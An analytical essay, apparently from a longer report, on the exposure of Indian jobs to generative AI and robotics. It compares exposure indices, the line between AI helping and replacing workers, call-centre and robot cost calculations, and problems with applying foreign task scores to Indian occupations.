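The case for low exposure is strong as a description of what today's generative AI can do, but weaker as a forecast. Its biggest gap is that the three measures barely consider robots or ordinary software. Garg and colleagues judged that AI plays a material part in only about 35% of the tasks open to automation in the poorest countries, compared with more than 70% in the richest. India is between the two.

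Robots matter more for the headline number, because so many Indians do physical work. The World Bank modelled what might happen to low- and middle-income countries by 2035. In its moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year. In its advanced scenario, breakthroughs in AI that controls machines raise this to 10% a year. Over ten years, 22% of the occupations that were unexposed at the start become exposed in the moderate scenario, and 65% in the advanced one.

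The exposed share of employment is 25% in the first scenario and more than half in the second, which would include many factory and farm jobs. The bank considers the moderate scenario the most likely. Its economists assumed the two rates rather than estimating them, so the exercise shows how much the exposed share depends on physical AI but very little about when physical AI will arrive. An occupation counts as exposed even if AI could only assist the people in it.

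The low estimates can also become outdated as language models improve. Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged the AI of 2023, and some firms now use AI agents that carry out office tasks by themselves. But better language models mostly affect people who already work with words and numbers. They could move workers from the 16.2% whose jobs AI could assist into the 4.5% whose jobs it could automate. They would have much less effect on the 54.8% in farm and elementary work. Even if every job in the World Bank's two groups became open to automation, the total would be about a fifth.

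The measures also miss some of AI's benefits. In the state of Telangana, AI-generated weather forecasts helped farmers make better decisions about production and investment, according to the World Bank. The farmers' jobs still have almost no exposure under these measures, because AI did not perform any of their tasks.

Losses can happen in the same way. India sells call-centre work, data processing and back-office services to companies in rich countries, and as AI improves, those companies may need fewer workers abroad. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace, but one platform is weak evidence about a whole industry. The World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and others that found no measurable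 effect.

If the work does leave, people outside the exposed jobs will be hurt too. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a call centre with 1,000 employees closes, and their spending had kept another 500 people in work as cooks, drivers, security guards and domestic workers. An exposure count would include only the 1,000 call centre jobs, but 1,500 people would be looking for work, a third of them from occupations with little or no exposure. They would also compete for jobs with people who had never dealt with a foreign client, which could push down pay for work that AI can't do.

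Sectors that employ few people can also contribute a lot to growth. In Kenya, computing, finance and professional services accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. India's proportions will differ. Its office jobs exposed to AI are also among the better-paid jobs that farm families hope their children will get. If AI slows the growth of those jobs, more young people will stay in farm and building work, which will keep the share of Indian workers exposed to AI low.

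## The view that AI will change more jobs than it ends

Generative AI rarely does everything a worker does, even in the office jobs it affects. Some tasks stay with a person because AI does them badly, customers want a human or the law requires one. Economists who expect AI to change more jobs than it ends argue that the people who keep those tasks will get more done.

Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes with each patient and another 9 minutes on notes and referral letters. In an eight-hour day she sees 20 patients. If AI drafts the paperwork and she needs one minute to check it, she can see 30. AI now does a third of the work she used to do, but she is worth more to the clinic because she treats 50% more patients an hour. If the clinic used to turn patients away, no one has to lose a job.

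The argument is weaker for a clerk who types invoices into a ledger. Once AI does the typing, only the checking remains, and that takes little time or training. To count the jobs that AI will help, researchers need a way to distinguish jobs like the doctor's from jobs like the clerk's.

### Telling help from replacement

Exposure scores alone can't show whether AI will change a job or end it. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), some economists treat the Felten score as a measure of how well AI complements workers, although a high score could equally mean that AI will replace them. The ILO's index takes into account how much the scores vary across a job's tasks.

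Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looked beyond tasks to the conditions in which people work. They reasoned that society is less likely to leave AI unsupervised where mistakes are grave, and that occupations with long training can more easily teach people to use it. From the O*NET database they took 11 descriptions of working conditions and one measure of required training, and grouped them into six components, each scored up to 100. The average of the six, divided by 100, is an occupation's potential complementarity, θ. They then adjusted the Felten exposure score:

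Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

where θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. That is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, and their exposure score stays as it was. The highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. A higher adjusted score means a greater risk that AI replaces the worker.

Mehdi and Frenette (2024) applied this method at Canada's statistics agency in *Exposure to artificial intelligence in Canadian jobs*. They found that family doctors and data-entry clerks were both highly exposed, but complementarity was high for the doctors and low for the clerks. The component scores below are invented to match that pattern.

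| Component | What raises the score | Doctor | Data-entry clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Talking face to face, public speaking | 80 | 50 |
| Responsibility | Answering for others' work, health and safety | 70 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors or close to other people | 56 | 26 |
| Criticality | Serious errors, frequent and free decisions | 70 | 50 |
| Lack of routine | Little automation so far, unstructured work | 50 | 40 |
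| Skills | Long education and training | 100 | 40 |
| θ (average ÷ 100) | | 0.71 | 0.41 |

If a doctor and a clerk both have an exposure of 6.5, on a scale where Canadian jobs run from about 5 to 7, the doctor's adjusted score is 6.5 × (1 − 0.40) = 3.9, which is a third lower than the clerk's score of 6.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 5.85.

The doctor could lose this protection if patients and regulators come to trust AI, even if her tasks stay the same. To allow for societies that are more willing to let AI act alone, Pizzinelli and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies (θ − θ_min) by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the doctor scores 5.2 and the clerk about 6.2. With a weight of zero, both return to 6.5.

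The combined score can also be misleading. A factory labourer with an exposure of 5 and the clerk's complementarity would score 4.5, which is worse than the doctor's score, although AI can do little of the labourer's work. Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that complementarity matters less at low exposure. They mostly sorted occupations into four groups instead, by whether each was above or below the median on exposure and on complementarity.

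Using the PLFS for 2018–19, they put 26% of Indian workers in highly exposed occupations: 14% where AI was more likely to help and 12% where it was more likely to replace. The 12% share includes farm workers and is very close to the 11.4% linked to the Great Lakes Institute. If the Great Lakes researchers used a similar method, their figure probably covers the whole workforce, contrary to what the comparison with Goldman Sachs suggested. But the 46 million figure doesn't fit, because 14% of 600 million is 84 million.

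The IMF economists also warned that the exposure score only ranks occupations, so it can't show how many workers are exposed. Because they set the cutoff for high exposure at the median, about half of all occupations would count as highly exposed however capable AI was.

### How many Indian jobs are on each side

The best Indian numbers for this view come from Mehta and colleagues. Using the ILO's scores, they classed 76.9% of workers as manual workers whom generative AI barely affects, 20.2% as workers whose jobs AI could augment and 2.9% as workers in jobs with high automation potential. In a workforce of 600 million, AI could help about 121 million people and replace about 17 million. Public administration, health and education had the most augmentable jobs, while finance, business services and communication had the most replaceable ones. Mehta and colleagues expect a gradual shift towards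 augmented work rather than a sudden disruption.

The IMF's figures imply that AI will help little more than one worker for each one it replaces. The Goldman Sachs estimates that Rediff reported fall between the IMF's and the ILO's, at about four to one. These gaps depend mainly on where researchers draw the line between help and replacement, and are too large to come from changes in India's job mix. The ILO's scores put few occupations in the most automatable group, whereas a split at the median puts half of all occupations on the less complementary side. All three estimates still have more workers helped than replaced, but the Great Lakes figures, taken at face value, have fewer.

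Workers in jobs that AI could help may not get that help. Gmyrek and colleagues found comparable potential for augmentation in developing and rich economies. But the ILO warned in its announcement of the research that disruption in developing countries may arrive faster than productivity gains, partly because of gaps in digital access. A clerk whose work AI can automate probably already has a computer, but a village schoolteacher whom AI could help may not. Only about 4% of rural Indian households owned a computer in 2022–23, though about 82% had a smartphone by 2025.

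Malik and Jain (2026), in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, make a similar point about whole sectors. Their paper is from ICRIER, a Delhi think tank that also surveyed IT firms for *AI and Jobs*. They divide the economy into four groups:

| Sector group | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Low-productivity sectors that employ many people | Little displacement for now, but workers may miss the gains |
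| Manufacturing | Some automation, and a chance to upgrade by adding services to goods |
| Knowledge-intensive services | AI assists workers, who may need much more training |
| Public and social sectors | Possibly very large productivity gains |

For the first group, the main danger is that workers miss out on AI's benefits. If AI makes large firms more productive but not small workshops, the workshops could lose customers without automating any tasks. Malik and Jain therefore want policy to spread AI widely through investment in skills, infrastructure and institutions. Their forecasts cover what AI may do in each sector, so they can't establish how many jobs will change or end.

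### Call centres and the demand for calls

The IIT Madras paper *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* applies its four levels to call centres. Checking a caller's one-time password is a task, and an agent's job combines it with resetting passwords and answering questions about orders. The occupation is customer service executive, and a fall in call-centre hiring is a labour-market outcome. The paper argues that commentators who jump from the task to the outcome overlook how jobs are redesigned in between.

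People who hold this view sort jobs into two groups. In one, AI does most of the routine tasks and a person checks the results or handles exceptions. In the other, a person still does the main work and uses AI as a tool. Which group a job falls into depends only partly on what AI can do. For example, AI can draft a company's accounts, but only a chartered accountant can certify them. Practitioners in Indian finance also report that fewer customers buy large loans and expensive insurance when an AI voice calls them, though nobody has published audited figures.

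Basic telephone support is the paper's clearest Indian example of the first regime. Voice AI increasingly handles password resets, appointment confirmations and payment reminders, using cheap, fairly modest models. Industry price guides put a human agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office, management and idle time, and a managed voice AI service at 4 to 9 rupees. The paper puts the human cost at four to five times the AI cost, but at the midpoints of those ranges, 14 and 6.5 rupees, it is only about twice as high. The cheapest human agents cost slightly less than the most expensive AI. The research firm Gartner expects AI's cost advantage to shrink, and forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved query, which is more than many offshore agents cost.

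Some firms have automated too much. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By May 2025 its chief executive had admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company was recruiting people again for disputes and complex cases while keeping AI on routine queries. Current models are much better than those of 2024, so the episode better illustrates the risk of automating too fast than a lasting limit on what AI can do.

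The agents who remain can spend their time on difficult calls, and each can deal with more customers. As at the hypothetical bookkeeping firm, the number of agents the employer needs depends on demand. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents and AI takes over 40% of the call time. The same volume of calls now needs 60 agents, so output per agent has risen by 67%. To keep all 100 agents, the centre would need 67% more calls.

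A lower price might bring in more calls, but AI isn't free. At 14 rupees a minute for people and 6.5 for AI, the average cost falls from 14 rupees to

0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 11 rupees

If the centre passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 21%. Each 1% cut in price would then have to increase the number of calls by more than 2% for all the agents to keep their jobs.

Cheaper support may not increase demand for routine calls by much, since it doesn't make customers lose their passwords more often. Companies might offer telephone help where they offered none before. They might also move work to India from more expensive countries, but call centres in those countries can buy the same AI.

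Customer service employed 2 to 2.5 million people in India in 2023. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, projects that this number will fall to 1.8 million or, if India acts strategically, rise to 3.1 million. If each agent handled 67% more work, as in the example, employing even 1.8 million people would require about a third more customer-service work than in 2023, and employing 3.1 million would require more than twice as much. NITI Aayog also projects up to 4 million new AI-related jobs over five years if India invests in training, though laid-off call-centre agents may not be able to get them.

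Jobs can disappear even if AI never takes over an entire job. If it takes over 90% of the work of ten data-entry clerks, each still has something to do, but one person could do all the remaining work. Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026) gave the more reassuring half of the IIT Madras argument in its headline. According to the paper, a job can also end when too few tasks remain to occupy someone.

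### Sewer robots and missing headcounts

Sewer cleaning is a different case, because the aim is to get people out of dangerous work. India made it illegal in 2013 to send people into manholes and septic tanks to clear them by hand, but 498 workers died cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026, according to government data. Chennai's water board has used a robot called Bandicoot since April 2024. It has arms, cameras and gas sensors, and the operator stays above ground. In their first year, the city's robots cleaned more than 5,000 manholes and storm drains. They typically cost more up front than human labour, so a city that looked only at cost might never buy them.

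The IIT Madras contributors describe the sanitation worker's job as "reimagined", from climbing into a manhole to operating a machine. Operating the machine is clearly a better job, but there is no independently verified public count of how many sewer workers have retrained to do it. The rest may have found other work or lost their income. Similar figures are missing for the paper's example of Hyundai's factory near Chennai, where inspectors are said to interpret the defects that scanners flag instead of doing the full visual check themselves. Without the number of inspectors before and after the change, the example doesn't show that the factory kept them all.

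The contributors admit most of these limits. They chose their cases as illustrations, not as a representative sample, and drew almost all of them from formal employers. Some of the figures are vendors' claims, and there is little Indian evidence on whether the changed jobs pay better or cause more stress. The contributors call their classification a hypothesis for others to test. The cases make it plausible that AI often changes a job without ending it, but they can't show how often.

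### Where beginners learn

The paper's most worrying argument is that an occupation can look augmented by AI in the statistics while its entry-level jobs disappear. A senior programmer who hands routine code to AI gets more done, as does a senior lawyer who hands it basic contract review. Junior staff used to do that work, and it taught them the judgement they needed for senior roles. A survey of 750 human-resources leaders by the companies Cognizant and Pearson found that AI already performs 37% of entry-level tasks in India, compared with 33% worldwide. These figures are managers' estimates, not measurements, but they suggest that the problem is close.

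One answer is to have beginners supervise AI. In the paper's example, a call-centre recruit would move from basic calls to difficult ones, then to judging the AI's answers, designing its conversations and finally managing operations. This might work, but correcting an answer may teach a beginner less than working one out, and a beginner may not know enough to spot a mistake.

Training beginners also costs money. A firm pays for their slow early years, and a rival can hire them once they are useful. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut junior hiring and look for experienced people elsewhere, even if it expects a shortage of them soon.

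## Whether routine work is the work AI replaces

A count of routine-heavy jobs would include sewing-machine operators, whose work no chatbot can do, but miss most of the junior programmers and lawyers whose training AI may disrupt. The people in routine jobs and the people in AI-exposed jobs are therefore largely different, as four common Indian jobs show.

| | Low exposure to generative AI | High exposure to generative AI |
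|---|---|---|
| More routine | Garment machine operator | Data-entry clerk |
| Less routine | Construction labourer | Software developer |

The rows follow the definition of routine work. The operator and the clerk repeat fixed steps, while the developer spends much of the day working out why something doesn't work. The labourer is harder to classify because he lifts and carries all day but has to adapt as the site changes. He could still count as routine on the routine index because his job involves so little planning.

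The columns are consistent with published scores. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, compared American job families on an existing measure of exposure to language models and on their own measure of exposure to robots. On both scales, zero is the average occupation and one unit is a standard deviation. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American job adverts from 0 to 1, using much the same formula as Eloundou's β. The last column gives their score for the occupation closest to each job.

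| Job | American job family | Language-model exposure | Robot exposure | Job-advert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment machine operator | Production | −0.80 | 0.98 | 0.057 (garment pressers) |
| Data-entry clerk | Office support | 0.69 | −0.69 | – |
| Software developer | Computing and mathematics | 1.45 | −1.11 | 0.749 (web developers) |
| Construction labourer | Construction and extraction | −1.33 | 1.12 | 0.052 (carpenters' helpers) |

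The computing figures come from only a few occupations with 0.2 million workers, because many American job codes had changed. However, the score for web developers is consistent with those figures.

The total depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 15 million garment machine operators, 3 million data-entry clerks, 2 million software developers and 30 million construction labourers.

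| Rule for calling a job "at risk" | Who counts | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Operators, clerks | 18 million | 36% |
| Routine, on an index that also picks up jobs with little planning | Operators, clerks, labourers | 48 million | 96% |
| Exposed to generative AI | Clerks, developers | 5 million | 10% |
| Both routine and exposed to generative AI | Clerks | 3 million | 6% |
| Exposed to robots | Operators, labourers | 45 million | 90% |

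The total ranges from 3 million to 48 million for the same workers and technology. Two-fifths of the people in the generative-AI count are developers, whom the routine count leaves out, so the generative-AI count is not just a stricter version of the routine count.

### Exposure now rises with skill

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models judge how much generative AI could speed up 44 kinds of task in each of 25 British occupational groups. They weighted the answers by how important 5,784 workers said each task was in their jobs, then ranked the workers by exposure.

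| Skill group | Average exposure percentile |
|---|---|
| Senior managers, professionals, technicians | 69 |
| Junior managers, associate professionals, clerks | 65 |
| Skilled trades, personal services, sales | 29 |
| Machine operatives, elementary and customer service workers | 14 |

Elementary construction workers ranked last of 78 occupations in exposure to AI. The nine models gave widely different estimates of how many jobs were highly exposed, but all of them ranked physical strength and stamina at the bottom of the 44 tasks. Reading and writing long documents ranked near the top.

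Henseke and colleagues point out that earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine manual and clerical work. That pattern has reversed for manual workers but not for clerks, who are in the second group, almost level with the professionals. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* found something similar when it compared older and newer measures. Frey and Osborne's older scores were highest in office support and in installation and repair. The newer AI scores are highest in fields such as finance, computing and education, but office support still scores high compared with other less-skilled jobs.

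A possible explanation is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play a decent game of draughts than to give it a toddler's ability to see and move. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) used the paradox to score about 19,000 American work tasks on four features, including how much tacit knowledge a task takes and how much data exists about it. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Exposure also rose with pay.

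The routine-task theory assumed that a programmer had to write down every step of a task before a computer could do it. A language model learns from examples instead, so whether it can do a job depends more on whether people have left a large record of the work and whether the result can be delivered on a screen. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online, but nobody has made a comparable record of how a seamstress feels a seam starting to pucker. Data entry is easy to automate by either standard, while sewing is easy only by the older one and programming only by the newer one.

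Skilled jobs seem to be more exposed to AI mainly because they contain more reading, writing and calculation, not because AI does skilled work better than simple work. Sartor and colleagues also used results from Mertens and colleagues, who asked experienced workers to judge language models' answers to tasks from their own fields. The models completed about 52% of computing and mathematical tasks to an acceptable standard, compared with 12% of construction tasks. Nearly all of that gap arose because there were fewer construction tasks that models could help with at all. On tasks where models could help, workers accepted between 50% and 69% of the answers in every field, with the lowest rate in legal work. These rates are averages over models from 2023 to 2025, so current models would do better.

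The very low scores for manual jobs also result partly from the scoring method. Wang and colleagues told their scoring model to assume that workers had only a laptop, and to count any task that needed robotics as unexposed. The garment presser's score of 0.057 therefore does not account for pressing machines. In one of their examples, an advert for a junior shop assistant, the model classed taking payments and stocking shelves as unexposed, although both are fairly routine. The job as a whole scored 0.07.

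### Robots and routine handwork

Supporters of the routine view can fairly reply that AI now controls machines as well as writing text. To measure this, Sartor and colleagues listed 16 things robots are meant to do, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground. They had a language model judge how closely each related to the 52 human abilities in O*NET, then scored occupations much as Felten did for AI.

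Sewing-machine operators ranked second of 774 occupations, garment pressers were in the top five, and telemarketers were third from the bottom. Across 22 job families, the ranking was almost the reverse of the one for language models, with a correlation of −0.93. Pile-driver operators ranked first for robots and scored zero in the job adverts.

If robots become as capable as assumed in this measure, many of the routine manual workers in the 197 million could be at risk after all. But physical jobs score high on the measure whether or not they are routine. The 20 most exposed occupations include airline pilots, bus drivers and tree trimmers, who all have to respond to changing conditions. Routine mattered more for older industrial robots, which repeated programmed movements. *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* found that robots designed to work beside people also have the most potential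 in repetitive physical jobs. Newer robots are meant to cope with unfamiliar objects and places. If they can, construction labourers will lose much of the protection that a changing site gives them.

The ranking is an upper bound, because it ignores cost and whether any existing robot can do the work. Cloth stretches, slips and folds, so a robot that sews has to see it, grip it and adjust its pull at the same time. The measure adds up robot capabilities one by one and can't represent a task that needs several at once. The sewing operator's second place in the ranking therefore probably exaggerates how easily a robot could replace her.

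Recent signs of robots in Indian industry mostly involve companies preparing to use them. In the newspaper column *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, Aiyar (2026) reported that the IT company TCS had set up a laboratory in Pune for "dark" factories, which run without workers and so don't need lighting. Hyundai, which has a factory near Chennai, plans to use more than 25,000 humanoid robots across its plants by 2030, though Aiyar doesn't say how many will be in India.

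A photograph published with the column shows factory workers in Karur, a textile centre in Tamil Nadu, with cameras strapped to their heads. Robotics developers use footage from such cameras to teach machines how hands handle objects. The caption doesn't give the cameras' purpose, but if they are for training robots, some Indian workers are already helping to create the record of manual work that has been missing.

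None of this shows that robots are replacing large numbers of Indian factory workers. The Goldman Sachs estimate that IANS reported covers generative AI, not robots, so it isn't evidence that robots won't replace these workers.

### AI agents and routine office work

The case that AI replaces routine work is much stronger in offices. Older office software could process an invoice only if the figures were in the expected places. An AI agent can read a badly scanned invoice, compare it with the order and write to the supplier about a discrepancy. Agents can now finish some office tasks that take a person many hours. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them.

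Some Indian companies have automated much of their customer service. According to Aiyar, bots at the lender Bajaj Finance call customers and close loans, and AI agents from LimeChat and Haptik handle 95% of customer queries and have cut staffing by four-fifths. If both figures are right and staffing follows workload, the remaining 5% of queries take up a fifth of the original work, so each takes about four times as long as the average query used to. That is plausible because people would be left with the harder queries. But Aiyar gives no source for the figures, and the two vendors' best clients may not be typical.

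AI agents strengthen the case that AI will replace routine clerical work, but they also make it less important whether an office job is routine. A bookkeeper's job used to be safer than a data-entry clerk's because it involved more exceptions, such as missing receipts and payments that didn't match. That advantage shrinks as agents get better at handling exceptions. According to an October 2025 World Bank report quoted in The Federal, AI, unlike earlier automation, could displace "non-routine, white-collar service sector jobs". In India, those include many of the 5.4 million jobs in IT and outsourced business services.

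When the Isaac Centre for Public Policy matched two American measures of AI exposure to Indian occupations, the most exposed groups included software professionals and clerks who work with numbers. The least exposed included construction labourers, cleaners and welders. A count of routine jobs would group the clerks with garment workers, but the clerks' exposure to generative AI is closer to that of software professionals.

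How routine a job is may still help predict which exposed workers firms will replace. Goldman's economists think clerical support has the highest substitution risk in India, and the IMF's complementarity score is lower for more structured work. A reasonable compromise is to use exposure to judge whether AI can do much of a job, and routine as one of several clues to whether the job will still need a person.

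### When automation would pay

The earlier example of a sewing robot, which cost 1.5 million rupees and replaced two operators, left out interest, electricity and repairs. With those included, the robot's cost is

yearly cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) + m

where P is the price, r the interest rate, n the number of years the robot lasts and m the yearly cost of running it. The first part is the equal yearly payment that would pay off a loan for the robot by the time it wears out. If the interest rate is 10%, the robot lasts eight years and running it costs 150,000 rupees a year, the yearly cost is 281,000 + 150,000 = 431,000 rupees.

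The low Indian wage is based on a figure from the Isaac Centre for Public Policy, which puts the average earnings of people who run a non-farm business without paid staff at 427 rupees a day, after inflation. That comes to about 128,000 rupees a year over 300 working days. These people aren't factory employees, but their earnings are a rough guide to what workers can get elsewhere. The monthly wage of 15,000 rupees is from the earlier example. The robot's price and running costs, the American wage and the exchange rate of 90 rupees to the dollar are assumptions.

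| Pay per operator | Two operators, per year | Robot, per year | Gain from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 427 rupees a day | 256,000 rupees | 431,000 rupees | −175,000 rupees |
| India, 15,000 rupees a month | 360,000 rupees | 431,000 rupees | −71,000 rupees |
| United States, $34,000 a year | 6,120,000 rupees | 431,000 rupees | 5,689,000 rupees |

The same robot loses money at either Indian wage but pays for itself in about three months in the United States. It would break even in India if operators earned about 18,000 rupees a month.

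But a factory could run the robot for two shifts, replacing four operators. If the running costs and lifespan stayed the same, the break-even wage would fall to about 9,000 rupees a month, and the robot would pay for itself at both Indian wages. If installing and programming the robot doubled its purchase price, the break-even wage for two shifts would rise to nearly 15,000 rupees. Sartor and colleagues note that installation and integration are major barriers compared with the price of the hardware, and that AI-controlled robots are supposed to reduce those costs. Low wages therefore protect operators only as long as robots remain expensive to set up.

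Call-centre work gives a different result. The price guides in the IIT Madras paper have midpoints of 14 rupees a minute for an Indian agent and 6.5 rupees for voice AI. For 300 minutes of calls a day, 300 days a year, the agent would cost 1.26 million rupees a year and the AI 585,000, so AI would save 675,000 rupees if it could take every call. An American agent paid $34,000 a year costs 3.06 million rupees even before office costs, so AI at the same price would save about 2.5 million.

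At these midpoint prices, AI saves money in both countries, though much more in the United States. IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs calls for India-specific labour* (2026) quoted the researchers as saying that how much of a job AI automates depends partly on "the economics of AI access itself".

Garg and colleagues found a similar split across countries. Clerical work was exposed even in poor countries, while manufacturing and plant operation became much more exposed as countries got richer. Their result is only partly independent support for the calculation, because they had instructed their model to take cost into account.

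### Which technology a routine job faces

The evidence suggests that a count of routine jobs combines several kinds of work that different technologies could automate. Garg and colleagues' method can separate them by classifying each task according to the mechanism that would produce its result. For example, if AI reads a form but fixed rules then settle the claim, they class the task as rule-based. The examples below apply the same idea to routine work in India.

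| Routine task | What could take it over |
|---|---|
| Copying figures from scanned invoices | Generative AI |
| Answering calls about a late delivery | Generative AI |
| Working out wages from hours and a fixed rate | Ordinary software |
| Sewing the same seam | A robot, if it can handle cloth and costs less than the operator |
| Harvesting a large, level wheat field | An ordinary combine harvester |
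| Weeding a small terraced plot by hand | Probably nothing cheaper than the labourer |

Generative AI is the main concern for routine work with words and numbers. Mishra's matching implies that 23 million workers are in this group, while the Great Lakes figure for substitution risk implies 68 million. Even at the higher figure, most of the 197 million are outside it.

Robots are the main concern for routine factory and warehouse work, and perhaps later for building work, whether or not it counts as routine. The remaining jobs could be replaced by older software or ordinary machinery, or have no affordable substitute. No published figures divide the 197 million workers among these groups, and the split depends heavily on whether the Great Lakes researchers counted field labour as routine.

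## Whether task scores from other countries fit Indian jobs

Dividing India's routine workers by the technology they face requires knowing what tasks people in each occupation do. India has no detailed national survey of these tasks, so most estimates use task scores from the United States or, in the ILO's case, Poland, and apply them to Indians with the same occupation code.

Shopkeepers illustrate the problem. Suppose an American runs a branch of a chain store and an Indian runs a small family grocery. The table uses invented figures to show how each spends the working week.

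| Task | Could AI halve the time? | American | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers and stocking shelves | No | 50% | 75% |
| Writing rotas, staff emails and sales reports | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| Doing orders and accounts on a computer | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Haggling with suppliers, remembering who owes money | No | 0% | 20% |

AI could speed up half of the American shopkeeper's work but only a twentieth of the Indian shopkeeper's. An analyst who borrowed the American score would give both of them 0.5. Shopkeepers are one of India's largest occupations, so this mistake could add millions of people to a national count of workers at risk. A borrowed score could also be too low, because an American description of the job may leave out work that an Indian grocer does, such as spending the evening answering orders by text message.

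### How much the same job differs between countries

Carbonero, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on labor markets in developing countries*, pointed out that countries differ in what people within an occupation do, as well as in how many people hold it. They applied American AI scores to Laos and urban Vietnam by using a language model to link descriptions of work with similar meanings, rather than by matching occupation codes. Workers in Laos were less likely than those in urban Vietnam to hold jobs that AI would transform and might partly take over. The scores for what AI can do were still American, so the method corrects only for differences in what workers do.

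In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) used surveys that ask workers about their own jobs. They chose 18 questions, such as how often a person uses a spreadsheet, gives presentations or does physical work for long periods. They used Americans' answers to estimate how each question relates to the abilities behind the Felten score, then applied those relationships to workers in 53 economies. Two accountants with the same occupation code can therefore get different scores if only one uses spreadsheets.

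Workers in low-income countries scored about 0.8 of an American standard deviation lower than workers in rich ones. Differences in tasks explained about 78% of the variation between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations only 22%. Because one of the surveys covered only towns, the researchers left farmers out in every country, so their result applies to roughly the half of India's workforce that doesn't farm. It need not contradict the earlier point that India's exposure is low mainly because so many people farm.

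Neither of the two main surveys has covered India. Lewandowski and colleagues predicted task scores for 55 more countries from those countries' general characteristics. Their full list covers about 89% of the world's workers, so it must include India, which has about a sixth of them. Even this much better method only estimates what Indian workers do.

Gmyrek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the ILO index. In poorer countries, people in highly exposed occupations used computers less and did less analysis and more physical work than people in the same occupations in rich countries. Adjusting for this moved Sri Lanka, India's neighbour, well down the ranking of countries by exposure.

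Missing answers weaken their evidence, though. In the survey of poorer countries, 38% of people on average did not answer the questions about reading at work, so the economists predicted all of those workers' tasks from how they used computers. The gap in analytical work is therefore partly a gap in computer use, and someone who solves hard problems on paper would appear to do little analysis.

Garg and colleagues used a model that classed 43.2% of tasks in low-income countries as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The order of occupations also differed more from the American order in low-income countries, where the typical correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.95 in high-income ones. India probably falls between the two groups. Local scores cut the errors in predicting firms' technology by about 13%, so the differences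 are probably at least partly real.

This research suggests that scores borrowed from other countries exaggerate India's exposure to AI, so the 23 million highly exposed workers implied by Mishra's figures may be too many. But American scores would probably make a count of routine jobs too low, because people in developing countries do more routine work. For example, an American score for a bookkeeper would overstate how much analysis an Indian bookkeeper does and understate how much copying.

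### From task scores to a headcount

The first step is to score the tasks, and the second is to average them by occupation:

occupation score = Σ(w × s)

where s is a task's score and w is its share of the job. Both steps depend on the list of tasks. The 44 activities that Henseke and colleagues used account for only about a third of British working hours. They assumed that the rest of the job was similar. When they treated the rest as fully exposed instead, their index became almost useless for predicting who used AI at work.

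The third step is a crosswalk that converts American occupation codes to India's NCO-2015 codes through the international list, ISCO-08. Several American occupations can end up in one Indian group, so someone has to decide how much each should count.

Suppose one group contains office stock clerks, who score 0.8, and warehouse checkers, who score 0.2. If 90% of the Americans in the group are office clerks, weighting by American employment gives 0.74, while a simple average gives 0.5. If 80% of the Indians in the group are warehouse checkers, the correct score for India is 0.32. Mishra used American employment weights for the two American measures, while the Isaac Centre for Public Policy used simple averages. Neither could use the Indian mix because the PLFS records only three digits of the occupation code.

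Longer crosswalks create more chances for error. The Isaac Centre's economists wanted to compare surveys from before and after India changed its codes, so they converted the Eloundou scores from the 2018 American codes to the 2010 ones, then to ISCO-08, then to an older international list, then to India's 2004 list and finally to NCO-2015. If each of those five links placed 95% of workers correctly and the errors were independent, only 77% would end up in the right place. Mishra's route was shorter, because ISCO-08 and NCO-2015 match one to one at three digits.

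In the fourth step, the analyst merges the scores with the PLFS. Mishra found a score for every worker's occupation code, but the code may not describe the worker's job accurately. The survey recorded 5.1% of employed upper-caste graduates as managing directors and chief executives. India doesn't have that many large companies, so many of these people probably run small businesses. A graduate who runs a grocery could therefore get the same score as someone who runs a bank.

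The fifth step applies the survey weights, which allow for some kinds of household being more likely than others to enter the sample. The weights in the PLFS data don't add up to the national population. The Isaac Centre therefore used them only to calculate shares, which it multiplied by population projections. With a cut-off for the sixth step, the whole calculation is

headcount = N × Σ(v × c) / Σv

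where N is the number of workers in the country, v is a respondent's weight, and c is 1 if the score for their occupation group reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't.

The size of the survey can make the result look more precise than it is. Mishra's sample included about one in every 1,300 workers. In a simple random sample of that size, the standard error on a share of one third would be equivalent to less than half a million workers. The actual standard error is larger because interviewers visit clusters of homes, but it is still small compared with the errors from task scores, crosswalks and cut-offs.

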